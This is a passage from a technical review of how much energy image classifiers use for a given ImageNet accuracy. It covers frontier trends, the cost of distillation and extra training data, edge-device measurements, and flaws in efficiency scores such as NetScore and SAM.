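- **Size.** Researchers have built more very large transformers than very large convolutional networks. When someone does scale up a convolutional network, it can end up in the same region, as EfficientNet-L2 did.
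- **Pretraining data.** Many of the large transformers learned from far more than the standard 1.28 million images.
- **Image size.** The most accurate models usually process images larger than 224 by 224 pixels, which takes more operations.

Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) introduced MLP-Mixer, a multilayer perceptron for images that doesn't use attention, and compared it with vision transformers of the same nominal size. A medium-sized Mixer trained only on the standard ImageNet subset was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than its transformer counterpart. The gap was 1.2 points for a larger pair pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, and 0.6 for a still larger pair pretrained on 300 million images. Because the models grew along with the data, the comparison doesn't separate the two effects, but it shows that the accuracy lost by leaving out attention isn't fixed.

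With very little training data, the order of the families can reverse. When Cortes and colleagues trained models on 10,000 images, the vision transformers were the least accurate, although the EfficientNets may have had an advantage from earlier training.

A fair comparison of architectures would need networks from different families with the same data, training method, image size and energy budget. The ConvNeXt paper, "A ConvNet for the 2020s", comes closest. It compares networks with the same layout, with and without attention, but it counts operations and doesn't measure energy.

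### Larger images

Yang and colleagues also examined input size, which developers can often change without designing a new network. The large version of Swin takes 69 GFLOPs for an image 224 pixels wide and 208 GFLOPs for one 384 pixels wide. Its accuracy rises from 86.3% to 87.3%, according to Liu, Lin and colleagues. If energy rises in proportion to operations, tripling the energy adds one point, slightly less than the 1.4 or so it would add at the frontier's rate of three points for ten times the energy.

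Oliveira-Filho, Silva-de-Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Phoeni6*, measured something that sounds similar but isn't. They ran AlexNet and MobileNet on 22,948 ImageNet pictures that both networks had classified correctly, and recorded the GPU's energy for pictures of different sizes. They ran each picture 100 times and discarded the first 50 runs as a warm-up. Straight lines fitted the results well:

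AlexNet: energy = 0.364 J + 0.58 J per million pixels

MobileNet: energy = 0.407 J + 0.21 J per million pixels

For a typical ImageNet photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, this gives 0.47 J for AlexNet and 0.45 J for MobileNet. Doubling the photograph's width and height raises the figures to 0.80 J and 0.56 J.

Oliveira-Filho and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra computation that larger images require. That extra computation is unlikely to be in the network itself. AlexNet's fully connected layers accept only one input size, so a program has to shrink every photograph to that size first, and the network then performs the same operations on each. More likely, larger files take longer to load, decode and shrink, and the GPU draws power while idle. This doesn't explain why AlexNet's line is almost three times as steep as MobileNet's, unless the two programs prepare their images differently.

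A second experiment supports the same conclusion. It used 50,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, each saved as a JPG, a PNG and an uncompressed BMP. Classifying the BMP files took about 20% less energy per image than classifying the JPG files, and the PNG files took 10–15% more. The network did the same work in all three cases, so the differences must come from reading and decoding the files.

Shrinking the photographs in advance was a poor way to save energy. To save about 10%, Oliveira-Filho and colleagues had to remove 74% of the pixels for AlexNet and 82% for MobileNet, and the networks got 39% and 51% of the pictures wrong. The shrunken pictures had less detail, but the networks still did the same amount of arithmetic. Running a network at a lower resolution would also lose some detail, but it would reduce the arithmetic.

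### How the frontier has moved

Yang and colleagues find that, year by year, new models have set records for highest accuracy, at high energy use, and for lowest energy use, while models with moderate energy use have improved less. The comparison uses the same hardware for old and new models, so none of these gains come from better chips.

One possible reason is that researchers put less effort into the middle of the energy range. A paper gets more attention for a record score or a network that fits on a phone than for a slightly more accurate model that uses the same energy as a ResNet-50. Networks in the middle may also have had less room to improve, since by the early 2020s they had already adopted most of the efficient building blocks and better training methods. The lack of progress from the smallest ConvNeXt in 2022 to Vision-TTT in 2026 is consistent with this.

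In a summary for general readers, Yang and Armour write that newer models are often slightly more accurate but tend to use much more energy. This describes the high-energy end, but at the low-energy end some newer models use less energy than older ones of the same accuracy. A model's age alone is therefore a poor predictor of its efficiency.

### Harder test sets

The ImageNet score could also understate what large models can do. The test contains many easy pictures that small models already get right, and the large models' advantage may appear only on harder ones.

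ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified, gives some support to this idea. Liu, Mao and colleagues tested ConvNeXt models on it:

| Model | Image side (pixels) | Extra training images | GFLOPs per image | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-T | 224 | no | 9 | 82.1% | 24.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 224 | no | 31 | 83.8% | 36.7% |
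| ConvNeXt-B | 384 | yes | 90 | 86.8% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 384 | yes | 358 | 87.8% | 69.3% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by less than 6 points on ImageNet and by 45 on ImageNet-A. The extra energy therefore improves recognition of unusual pictures far more than the standard ImageNet score suggests. But over half of the ImageNet-A gain comes from using larger images and more training data with the same network, ConvNeXt-B, and the extra data do not increase the energy used per classification. Moving from that version of ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-XL takes four times the arithmetic and adds 7 points.

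Harder test sets also have label errors, sometimes more than ImageNet does. They are often built by keeping the images that existing models get wrong, which tends to keep mislabelled images because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong label. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and half of it comes from ImageNet. Guo checked that half and found that 32% of the images have no correct label. For ImageNet-A, a single annotator labelled a sample without seeing any model's answers and put the share at 10%, about the same as in ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues give a lower bound for ImageNet-A that works out at 5.8%. Neither ImageNet-A estimate is large enough to explain a gain of 45 points.

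Models also still have some room to improve on ImageNet-Hard after its labels are corrected. When Guo accepted only classes that the annotators had found in the picture, the best of 103 models scored 65.3% on the ImageNet half. In another test, Guo started with the validation images that at least 50 of the 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers get wrong. Guo kept the 444 that, according to both relabellings, show only the class in their label. On these images, 36 other models, most of them trained on much larger collections, averaged 44%. The original 66 could average at most 24%, because no more than 16 of them got any given image right. The difference suggests that broader training helps with truly hard pictures, but the test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from larger networks or how much energy it takes.

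### Use as a backbone

Developers use many image classifiers only as backbones, removing the final layer and using the rest to turn images into features for another task, such as finding objects or outlining tumours. A large model that gains little accuracy on ImageNet might still be worth its energy if its features are more useful for these tasks.

Larger backbones do improve object detection. In tests by Liu, Mao and colleagues, a detector built on ConvNeXt-T scored 50.4 on a standard 100-point measure of detection quality, and one built on ConvNeXt-XL scored 55.2. The larger detector needed only 2.6 times as many operations in total, because the rest of the detector performs many operations whichever backbone it uses. Some of the gain again came from pretraining on more images, which raised the score of the same ConvNeXt-B detector from 52.7 to 54.0.

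On narrower tasks, the advantage can be tiny. *acuSimNet* (2026) describes a system that locates acupuncture points on the head and neck and determines which are visible. With ConvNeXt-Large as its backbone, the system was right about visibility 95.9% of the time, compared with 95.3% for DenseNet-201, but it ran at about a tenth of the speed, and its developers chose DenseNet.

*Energy Vision--Language--Action* (2026), a study of home electricity management, compared six backbones and found almost no difference in prediction error. MobileNet had the lowest error, while ConvNeXt and Swin took more than twice as long per example and did slightly worse. Both tasks are specialised, and neither study measured the backbones' energy use. A developer can find out whether a large backbone is worth the energy by first testing a small one on the same task.

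## How much energy a fixed accuracy needs

In September 2014, VGG-16 reached 71.6% accuracy on ImageNet using 31 GFLOPs per image. In January 2018, MobileNetV2 reached 72.0% using 0.60 GFLOPs, about a fiftieth as many operations. The energy needed for a given accuracy has also fallen, but by less than the operation count, and part of the energy use has moved from running the networks to training them.

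### About 70% accuracy, 2014 to 2018

The collection by Desislavov and colleagues contains five networks that score close to 70%:

| Model | Released | Top-1 accuracy (%) | GFLOPs per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | September 2014 | 71.6 | 31 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 69.8 | 3.0 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 70.6 | 1.14 |
| MobileNetV2 | January 2018 | 72.0 | 0.60 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | July 2018 | 69.4 | 0.30 |

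The factor of 50 depends heavily on starting with VGG-16. GoogLeNet came out 13 days later and needed a tenth of the operations, so most of the apparent progress happened within two weeks. GoogLeNet is the fairer starting point, because it needed the fewest operations of any model at the time to reach about 70% accuracy. From GoogLeNet to ShuffleNetV2, the operation count fell tenfold in just under four years, halving every 14 months.

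The same collection allows similar comparisons at higher accuracies:

| Accuracy | Earlier model (GFLOPs) | Later model (GFLOPs) | Reduction | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 70% | GoogLeNet, 2014 (3.0) | ShuffleNetV2, 2018 (0.30) | 10-fold | 14 months |
| 75–77% | ResNet-50, 2015 (7.6) | EfficientNet-B0, 2019 (0.78) | 10-fold | 13 months |
| 80% | Inception-ResNet V2, 2016 (26) | EfficientNet-B2, 2019 (2.0) | 13-fold | 11 months |
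| 83% | PNASNet-5, 2017 (50) | EfficientNet-B4, 2019 (8.4) | 6-fold | 7 months |

Operation counts fell faster at higher accuracies, probably in part because a network that sets an accuracy record tends to use more operations than it needs. Its designers were after accuracy and had little reason to trim it. The last row also covers only 18 months, which is too short to reveal much about the long-run rate.

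### AlexNet's operation count, seven years later

Accuracy has also risen among models that need about as much arithmetic as AlexNet, which scored 56.5% with 1.42 GFLOPs. Its immediate successor, ZFNet (2013), gained less than four points and needed 65% more operations. At about AlexNet's operation count, MobileNet reached 70.6% in 2017, a widened MobileNetV2 reached 74.7% in 2018, and EfficientNet-B1 reached 79.1% in 2019. A version of EfficientNet-B1 trained on extra data reached 81.5% later that year.

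These networks don't necessarily use the same energy as AlexNet. EfficientNet-B1 has many depthwise layers, which leave a GPU idle while data loads, but it has only 7.8 million parameters to fetch, compared with AlexNet's 61 million.

### Raising accuracy through training alone

The last step, from 79.1% to 81.5%, changed only the values of the parameters, so it added nothing to the energy per image. Other improvements to training also raise accuracy without adding to the energy per image.

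The simplest way to improve a model's accuracy is to use better training methods. In the ConvNeXt paper, retraining ResNet-50 with newer methods raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 adds only 1.7 points in the collection and triples the operations.

In ordinary training, each picture comes with one correct label. In distillation, a larger network that has already learned the task (the teacher) also classifies the picture, and a smaller network (the student) learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives 70% to "strawberry" and 25% to "apple", the student learns something about both fruits from one picture.

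Extra training images also help, even without human labels. In a method called Noisy Student, a teacher model labels 300 million unlabelled images, and a student model learns to predict those labels from images distorted to make the task harder.

The collection lists several networks both with and without such additions:

| Network | GFLOPs | Accuracy without (%) | Addition | Accuracy with (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
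| EfficientNet-B1 | 1.40 | 79.1 | Noisy Student | 81.5 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 3.6 | 81.6 | Noisy Student | 84.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 74 | 84.3 | Noisy Student | 86.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | about 8 | 77.8 | 940 million extra images | 82.2 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 17.6 | 83.9 | full ImageNet collection | 85.0 |
| DeiT-small | about 9 | 79.9 | distillation | 81.2 |
| CaiT-S36 | 27.8 | 83.3 | distillation | 84.0 |

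At this level, gaining even a few points of accuracy from a larger network takes many more operations. EfficientNet-B3 with Noisy Student is within 0.2 points of an ordinary EfficientNet-B7, which needs 20 times as many operations. This reduction is larger than any in the previous table, and it came entirely from training.

### What the training costs

Longer or more elaborate training uses more energy. For ResNet-50, the newer recipe's 210 additional passes through the training set require about as much arithmetic as classifying 800 million images. An operator who uses the resulting model instead of ResNet-152 saves the equivalent of two ResNet-50 classifications per image, which offsets the additional training after about 400 million images.

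For distillation, suppose that one classification takes s operations with the student and t with the teacher. An ordinary training step takes about 3s per picture. Distillation adds one pass through the teacher:

operations per picture in training = 3s + t

If the teacher is ten times as large as the student, each step takes 13s instead of 3s, more than four times as much. This doesn't include training the teacher.

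Noisy Student can require far more computation. The teacher for the small EfficientNets was probably EfficientNet-L2, which takes about 1,040 GFLOPs per image at full resolution. At that rate, labelling 300 million pictures takes 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations. The resulting EfficientNet-B1 is about as accurate as an ordinary EfficientNet-B3 and uses 2.2 GFLOPs less per picture, so it would have to classify roughly 140 billion pictures to save as much computation as the labelling used. That would take 39 years for a service that handles ten million pictures a day, or two weeks for a photo app that handles ten billion a day.

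This accounting is harsh on the small model, because the same labels can train many students, which anyone can then download. But some efficient small models exist only because someone first built a very inefficient large one, and counting only the small model's 1.4 GFLOPs understates that dependence.

### From operations to joules

Two corrections turn a saving in operations into a saving in energy. Newer chips make it larger, and poor utilisation makes it smaller.

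Desislavov and colleagues estimate that the GTX 980, a 2014 chip, performs 30 GFLOPs per joule and the V100, a 2018 chip, performs 119 on image models, a gain of 3.9 times.

Their collected Nvidia test results give a rough idea of how much to discount theoretical savings for hardware utilisation. EfficientNet-B0 needs about a tenth of ResNet-50's operations, but on a V100 in PyTorch it was only 1.8 times as fast with mixed precision and 2.4 times as fast with 32-bit numbers. If the card drew equal power for both models, the energy saving was about twofold instead of tenfold, which suggests dividing the theoretical saving by 4 or 5. Small model size isn't the only cause, since EfficientNet-B4 needs about as many operations as ResNet-50 but ran at a quarter of the speed.

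| Step | VGG-16 to MobileNetV2 | GoogLeNet to MobileNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer operations | 52-fold | 5-fold |
| Better chips | 3.9-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Both together | about 200-fold | about 20-fold |
| After the discount for poor utilisation | 40- to 50-fold | 4- to 5-fold |

On a busy GPU, the energy needed for about 70% accuracy fell by a factor of between 4 and 50 from 2014 to 2018. The discount is uncertain because it comes from a different pair of networks. It may be larger for VGG-16, whose large, regular layers suit a GPU. GoogLeNet's parallel branches suit a GPU less well, so the 4- to 5-fold figure may be too low.

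The saving is much smaller on a mostly idle card. Sancar's measurements of VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 imply that it shrinks by a factor of about 14, which would make it 15-fold relative to VGG-16 and only 1.4-fold relative to GoogLeNet.

Hardware and software have improved since 2018. For ResNet-50, a tuned data-centre system in 2024 used about a tenth of the energy estimated for a V100. If MobileNetV2's energy use fell by the same factor, the saving on a busy card over the decade would be 40-fold to 500-fold, but MobileNetV2 may well have improved less because it is a small depthwise network.

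### Two estimates of algorithmic progress

Two well-known studies also hold accuracy fixed, but they mainly measure the arithmetic needed for training.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained a series of published networks and counted the operations each needed to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it. The total fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, halving every 16 months.

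They also split the total into its two parts:

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Only the middle column applies to the energy used per classification. EfficientNet-B0 matched AlexNet after four passes through the data, compared with AlexNet's 90, which accounts for most of its 44-fold gain in training efficiency. Its saving per classification is only twofold. GoogLeNet reaches AlexNet's accuracy with less than a quarter of the training arithmetic but needs more than twice as much arithmetic per classification. Training a capable network and stopping early can keep training compute low, but keeping inference compute low requires the smallest network that can reach the target accuracy, however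 long it takes to train.

The 44-fold figure also depends on choices about training. AlexNet got within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly the newer networks learn, which often raised those networks' measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

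For inference, they report that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times fewer operations after five years, and that EfficientNet-B0 matched ResNet-50's with 10 times fewer after three and a half. The operations needed therefore halved every 15 and 13 months, respectively, close to the halving times in the table above. The factor of 18 must refer to a reduced ShuffleNet with about 0.08 GFLOPs, because the standard one uses only 5.5 times fewer operations than AlexNet (and is much more accurate).

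Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, retrained nothing. They fitted a statistical model to published results for 124 networks, in which accuracy depends on training compute, the amount of data and the year. The part for compute is

compute score = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

At fixed compute, the score rises by 0.159 in a year, the same gain as multiplying the compute by e^(0.159 ÷ 0.154), or 2.8. The compute needed for the same score therefore halves every 12 × ln 2 × 0.154 ÷ 0.159 = 8 months. The published figure is nine months because it averages over many resampled versions of the data.

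The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, a halving time of 25 months gives a tenfold saving, nine months gives about 650-fold, and four months gives 2-million-fold. The 44-fold gain falls within that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute much of the difference to AlexNet's accuracy being easy to reach. They estimate a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80% and about three weeks for 88%. Old designs might not have reached 88% with any realistic amount of compute, so almost any network that does reach it looks like enormous progress. They also suggest that retrained old networks benefit from newer software, but that seems a weaker explanation, since faster software doesn't change how many operations a network performs.

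Their rate is also a poor guide to energy per image because it counts every improvement that makes training more efficient, even if the finished network stays the same size. It also excludes networks designed with automated search, such as EfficientNet, which account for most of the savings at inference since 2017.

### Equal accuracy on one small board

Direct measurements at equal accuracy are now available for small networks. Setyawan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MicroViTv2*, ran a range of them on a Jetson AGX Orin, another of Nvidia's small computers, in batches of 64 images for 60 seconds each. Five of the networks score about 72% on ImageNet:

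| Model | Accuracy (%) | GFLOPs per image | Images per second | Power (W) | Energy per image (mJ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0 | 0.63 | 782 | 27.1 | 34.6 |
| RepVGG-A0 | 72.4 | 2.8 | 1,563 | 31.9 | 20.0 |
| FasterNet-T0 | 71.9 | 0.68 | 1,955 | 28.1 | 14.4 |
| SHViT-S1 | 72.8 | 0.48 | 2,111 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| MicroViTv2-S1 | 72.7 | 0.50 | 2,368 | 25.8 | 10.8 |

MicroViTv2-S1, released eight years after MobileNetV2, uses less than a third of the energy but performs only about 20% fewer operations. Nearly all of the saving comes from using operations that the chip runs more efficiently.

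RepVGG-A0 is the clearest case. It performs more than four times as many operations as MobileNetV2 and uses 42% less energy. During training, each of its layers has three parallel branches: a 3-by-3 convolution, a 1-by-1 convolution and a plain copy of the input. The layer adds up their outputs. Since all three are linear, a single 3-by-3 filter can do the same job:

3-by-3 filter + 1-by-1 filter (padded with zeros) + copy = one 3-by-3 filter

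The branches make the network easier to train without adding to the energy per image, because the designers merge them after training and the chip runs one ordinary convolution. MicroViTv2 uses the same method, so it also moves some of the effort into training.

Setyawan and colleagues also replaced the attention step in the medium-sized MicroViTv2 with another published design. Operations rose by 8% and accuracy barely changed, but energy per image rose from 14.9 to 26.5 mJ.

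### Classifiers that use a few millijoules

*CoDAT* (Setyawan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from largely the same group, reports even lower energy use, with CoDAT-S using 8.3 mJ per image on a Jetson AGX Orin at 77.6% accuracy. The model was trained without distillation or extra data. CoDAT-S reduces a 256-pixel-wide image to a 16-by-16 grid before its main blocks. In the first of these, it computes attention on a grid half as wide and half as high, which has a quarter of the positions and therefore a sixteenth of the pairs to compare.

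The figure needs some caution because the two papers report different energy use for the same older network, MicroViT-S3. Both list a speed of about 1,325 images per second on this type of board, but *MicroViTv2* gives 22.5 mJ per image and *CoDAT* gives 9.4 mJ. Almost all of the difference is in the recorded power, 29.8 W in *MicroViTv2* and 13.1 W in *CoDAT*, so the researchers may have read different sensors or measured power under a different load. At 29.8 W, CoDAT-S would use about 20 mJ per image. Rankings within each paper are more trustworthy than comparisons between them.

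Even 20 mJ is less than a quarter of the 90 mJ estimated for AlexNet on a GTX 680, and the accuracy is 21 points higher. But the energy savings since 2019 haven't come from doing less arithmetic. CoDAT-S needs 1.16 GFLOPs per image, more than the 0.78 that EfficientNet-B0 needed to reach 77.1%.

Energy per image still depends heavily on the device. CoDAT-S used 125 mJ on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, about 15 times its listed figure on the Jetson. Two slightly less accurate networks used a little less energy on the same processor. In the MLPerf tests, the tuned system in a large data centre about matched the Jetson figure, using 8.7 mJ for ResNet-50, which performs more than six times as many operations as CoDAT-S.

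The lowest figures come from simpler tasks. In *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities*, Capogrosso and Magno (2026) prepared four small networks for CubeSats, miniature satellites built from 10-centimetre cubes. They removed the least important filters in three rounds, retraining after each, from every network except MCUNetV1, which was already designed for tiny devices. They converted the numbers in all four networks to 8 bits and tested the networks on the ground, on a microcontroller with 4.2 MB of memory and a built-in accelerator.

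Energy per image ranged from 0.68 to 6.45 mJ. SqueezeNet used the least, classifying land cover with 92.7% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures 64 pixels wide. EfficientNet reached 96.2% on the same pictures with 2.86 mJ. Neither score is comparable with ImageNet accuracy, because EuroSAT has only ten classes. The highest figure was for EfficientNet on 224-pixel photographs of disasters.

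Capogrosso and Magno also simulated splitting classification between a satellite and the ground. A compressed MobileNetV3 on the satellite classified every EuroSAT picture and sent down only the 14% where its confidence was below 95%. A larger version on the ground then classified those again, which raised overall accuracy from 90.1% to 95.2%.

Their aim was to save radio bandwidth, but the same arrangement can save energy wherever most pictures are easy:

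average energy = small model + share passed on × large model

If the small model uses 0.01 J per image and the large one 0.2 J, passing 14% of the images on to the large model uses an average of 0.038 J per image, less than a fifth of what the large model would use alone. The combination is slightly less accurate than the large model, which would have scored 96.3% in the satellite test. This is probably because the small model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer.

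## How progress should be measured

Leaderboards for image classifiers usually rank models by accuracy and leave out the resources needed to run them. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) objected and asked researchers to report efficiency alongside accuracy. Most researchers in the area now agree that some measure of resource use should be reported with accuracy. Choosing one is harder, because the measures rank models differently and every attempt to combine accuracy and resource use into a single score has had defects.

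### Green AI and the case for large models

Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading AI conferences and noted the main contribution each claimed. At CVPR, the main computer vision conference, 75% of the papers aimed at accuracy and 20% at efficiency. With only about 20 papers per conference, the true shares could easily be 15 points higher or lower, but the imbalance is too large to be due to chance.

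They describe the cost of a research result as proportional to three quantities:

cost ∝ E × D × H

E is the computation needed to process one example, D the size of the training set and H the number of experiments the researchers ran. A leaderboard that lists only accuracy omits all three. Energy per image corresponds to E, the only one of the three that still adds to energy use after training ends. *Green AI* (2025), a review with the same main title as the 2019 paper, found that most authors still use the earlier paper's definition of Green AI as research that produces new results while taking the amount of computation into account.

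The usual reply is that other researchers soon find ways to match a large model's abilities with less computation. Schwartz and colleagues largely accept this. They consider computationally intensive research valuable and present more efficient research as an option, not a requirement. Desislavov and colleagues observe that within a couple of years of a record-setting model, another model usually reaches similar accuracy with far fewer operations, as EfficientNet-B4 did after PNASNet-5. The accuracy of some small models also comes directly from training with a large teacher network.

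Large models can be worth building, but their energy use should still be reported. A leaderboard with an energy column would still show which model holds the accuracy record, and it would also show when another model matched that record with a tenth of the energy. A leaderboard that lists only accuracy doesn't show that saving.

### One set of models, several rankings

Adding efficiency to a results table requires choosing how to measure it. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared published image classifiers by parameters, operations and speed. The EfficientNets had the best accuracy for a given number of parameters or operations, but the Swin transformers had the best accuracy for a given speed, measured in images per second on a V100. An author can therefore make either family look more efficient by choosing the measure.

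The disagreement comes partly from how the EfficientNets were designed. The computer search behind them selected networks with few operations, but it had no comparable penalty for layers that run slowly on a GPU.

Their clearest example is a single vision transformer, ViT-B, with patches of different sizes:

| Patch side (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs per image | Milliseconds per image |
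| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 86.5 | 157 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 86.6 | 35 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 88.2 | 8.8 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 95.3 | 1.9 | 0.11 |

The version with the most parameters is the fastest, by a factor of 65. Larger patches need more parameters to turn their pixels into vectors, but the model has far fewer patches to process.

Depth also affects speed. Dehghani and colleagues compared a deep, narrow transformer with a shallow, wide one that had about the same number of parameters and operations. The deep one was more accurate, but its advantage largely disappeared when they took speed into account. This is because a chip has to work through layers in order, while it can split a wide layer among its arithmetic units.

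Schwartz and colleagues recommended operation counts over electricity use, which depends on the hardware and so makes comparisons between laboratories unfair. But operation counts miss large differences in energy, such as the threefold gap between ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/32. It seems better to report measured energy along with the chip, software and batch size, and to include the operation count for readers who have other hardware.

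Speed is a fair substitute for energy when every model runs the GPU near its power limit. Swin's speed advantage on the V100 was therefore probably an energy advantage too, at least with full batches.

### Accuracy per joule

Accuracy divided by energy, the most obvious single score, can rank a useless program above a good classifier. Yang and colleagues illustrate this flaw with a program that answers "goldfish" to every image, which is right 0.1% of the time and uses almost no energy. If it used a millionth of a joule per image, it would score 100,000 percentage points per joule. CoDAT-S, one of the lowest-energy real classifiers, scores about 9,300, with 77.6% accuracy and 8.3 mJ per image.

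Yang and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum accuracy, which excludes the goldfish program. Ranking the remaining models by accuracy per joule gives nearly the same order as ranking them by energy alone, because models with 75% and 90% accuracy differ by a factor of only 1.2 in accuracy but can differ by a factor of hundreds in energy. One may as well state the accuracy a task needs and look for the model that reaches it with the least energy.

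### A weighted score with a moving scale

For users who want to trade accuracy against energy, Yang and colleagues propose a second score:

score = 100 − (W × E/N + (1 − W) × (100 − A))

A is accuracy in percent, E is energy per image, N is the highest energy per image of any model in the comparison, and W is a user-chosen weight between 0 and 1. The score starts at 100 and subtracts one penalty for energy use and another for accuracy below 100%. As printed, E/N ranges from 0 to 1 while 100 − A ranges from 0 to 100, so at equal weights the model that uses the most energy would lose only as much for it as for one percentage point of accuracy. The example below treats E/N as a percentage, which is presumably the intended meaning.

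Suppose a small model has 80% accuracy and uses 0.1 J, and a medium one has 86% and uses 1 J. With W at 0.5, the result depends on the third model in the comparison:

| Third model | Small model's score | Medium model's score | Third model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 87% accuracy, 2 J | 87.5 | 68.0 | 43.5 |
| 90% accuracy, 100 J | 89.95 | 92.5 | 45.0 |

The small model scores best by a wide margin in the first row, but the medium model scores best in the second, although neither model has changed. The 100 J model stretches the scale so far that the tenfold energy difference between the other two accounts for less than half a point.

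At equal weights, one percentage point of accuracy offsets N/100 joules. This is 0.02 J in the first row and 1 J in the second, because N is set by the model that uses the most energy. In the real data, energy spans a factor of 10,000, and a model that uses a hundredth of the maximum loses only half a point for it. A fixed N would stop new entries from changing the order of the existing ones, but someone would still have to choose its value.

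### NetScore

Wong (2018), in *NetScore*, proposed a score that needs no measurements:

NetScore = 20 × log₁₀(a² ÷ (√p × √m))

Here a is top-1 accuracy in percent, p is the number of parameters in millions, and m is the number of multiply-adds in billions. Wong squared the accuracy and gave p and m smaller exponents because an inaccurate network is useless however small it is. The logarithm compresses the wide range of results.

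In a ranking of 60 networks, a version of SqueezeNext came first, followed by CondenseNet and MobileNetV2. The SqueezeNets had done best on an older score, accuracy divided by the number of parameters, but they dropped in this ranking because they perform more operations than the MobileNets.

Even with accuracy squared, the formula strongly favours small networks. Doubling the operations lowers the score by 3 points, and accuracy has to rise by 19% to offset that, for example from 72% to almost 86%. A program with one parameter, one multiply-add and 0.1% accuracy would still score 110, while good small transformers score just under 70.

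NetScore has no energy term, and it gives parameters the same weight as operations, although parameters were clearly the weaker predictor of energy in the Oxford measurements. It can help shorten a list of candidate models before anyone measures them, but it can't determine which one uses the least energy.

### The Sustainable Accuracy Metric

Gowda, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Watt for What*, put measured electricity into the formula:

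SAM = β × accuracyᵅ ÷ log₁₀(electricity)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and electricity, including the electricity used in training, is in kilowatt-hours. The exponent α makes gains at high accuracy count for more. β multiplies every score by the same number, so it can't affect a ranking. Both constants are set to 5.

Gowda and colleagues set α to 5 because smaller values always ranked MobileNetV2 first, "regardless of more recent research findings". At 5, EfficientNetV2 took the lead and newer transformers became competitive. Because α was chosen to put the expected models near the top, the ranking is weak evidence that those models are better. Gowda and colleagues acknowledge that neither constant has an intrinsic meaning.

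The logarithm causes a more basic problem, because the ranking can depend on the unit. Take one model with 75% accuracy that used 10 kWh and another with 80% that used 100 kWh:

| Unit | 75% accuracy, 10 kWh | 80% accuracy, 100 kWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kilowatt-hours | 1.19 | 0.82 |
| Watt-hours | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The first model scores higher when energy is measured in kilowatt-hours, but the second scores higher in watt-hours. The logarithm is zero at exactly one unit of energy and negative below that, so the score can be negative, although Gowda and colleagues say it never is. For a classifier that uses 0.1 J per image, SAM in joules is negative, and higher accuracy lowers it further.

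### Thirteen transformers on two devices

Amanzhol and Park (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Vision Transformer Inference for Edge-AI Deployment*, used both scores. They ranked 13 vision transformers by NetScore, then ran each on 1,000 pictures on a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer, and on a laptop with an RTX 3050. They calculated SAM from the total joules, which keeps the logarithm positive. The table shows seven of the models, with energy converted to joules per ImageNet picture:

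| Model | GFLOPs | Published accuracy (%) | NetScore | Jetson TX2 (J) | RTX 3050 (J) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 1.0 | 79.4 | 69.2 | 1.18 | 0.48 |
| TinyViT-5M, distilled | 2.6 | 80.7 | 67.8 | 2.01 | 0.47 |
| LeViT_Conv_192 | 1.4 | 79.9 | 67.3 | 1.07 | 0.41 |
| TinyViT-11M, distilled | 4.0 | 83.2 | 63.4 | 2.49 | 0.51 |
| PoolFormerV2-S24 | 6.8 | 80.7 | 57.7 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
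| TinyViT-21M, distilled | 8.6 | 84.8 | 57.5 | 3.99 | 0.69 |
| ViT-S | 9.2 | 79.8 | 56.0 | 2.45 | 0.67 |

EfficientViT-B1 had the best NetScore but never came first in the measurements. Amanzhol and Park conclude that the best model depends on the device and the task. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, LeViT_Conv_192 ranked first by SAM on the Jetson, and the distilled TinyViT-11M ranked first on the laptop. On ImageNet, the same TinyViT ranked first on both devices, but LeViT replaced it on the Jetson when they changed both constants in SAM from 5 to 1.

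Much of this comes from how the score weighs accuracy against energy. LeViT_Conv_192 used the least energy, or within 0.2% of the least, on both devices and both sets of pictures. On the Jetson, the TinyViT used 2.3 times as much energy but still scored higher, because the score raises accuracy to the fifth power and takes the logarithm of energy, which shrinks the energy difference to a penalty of about 11%.

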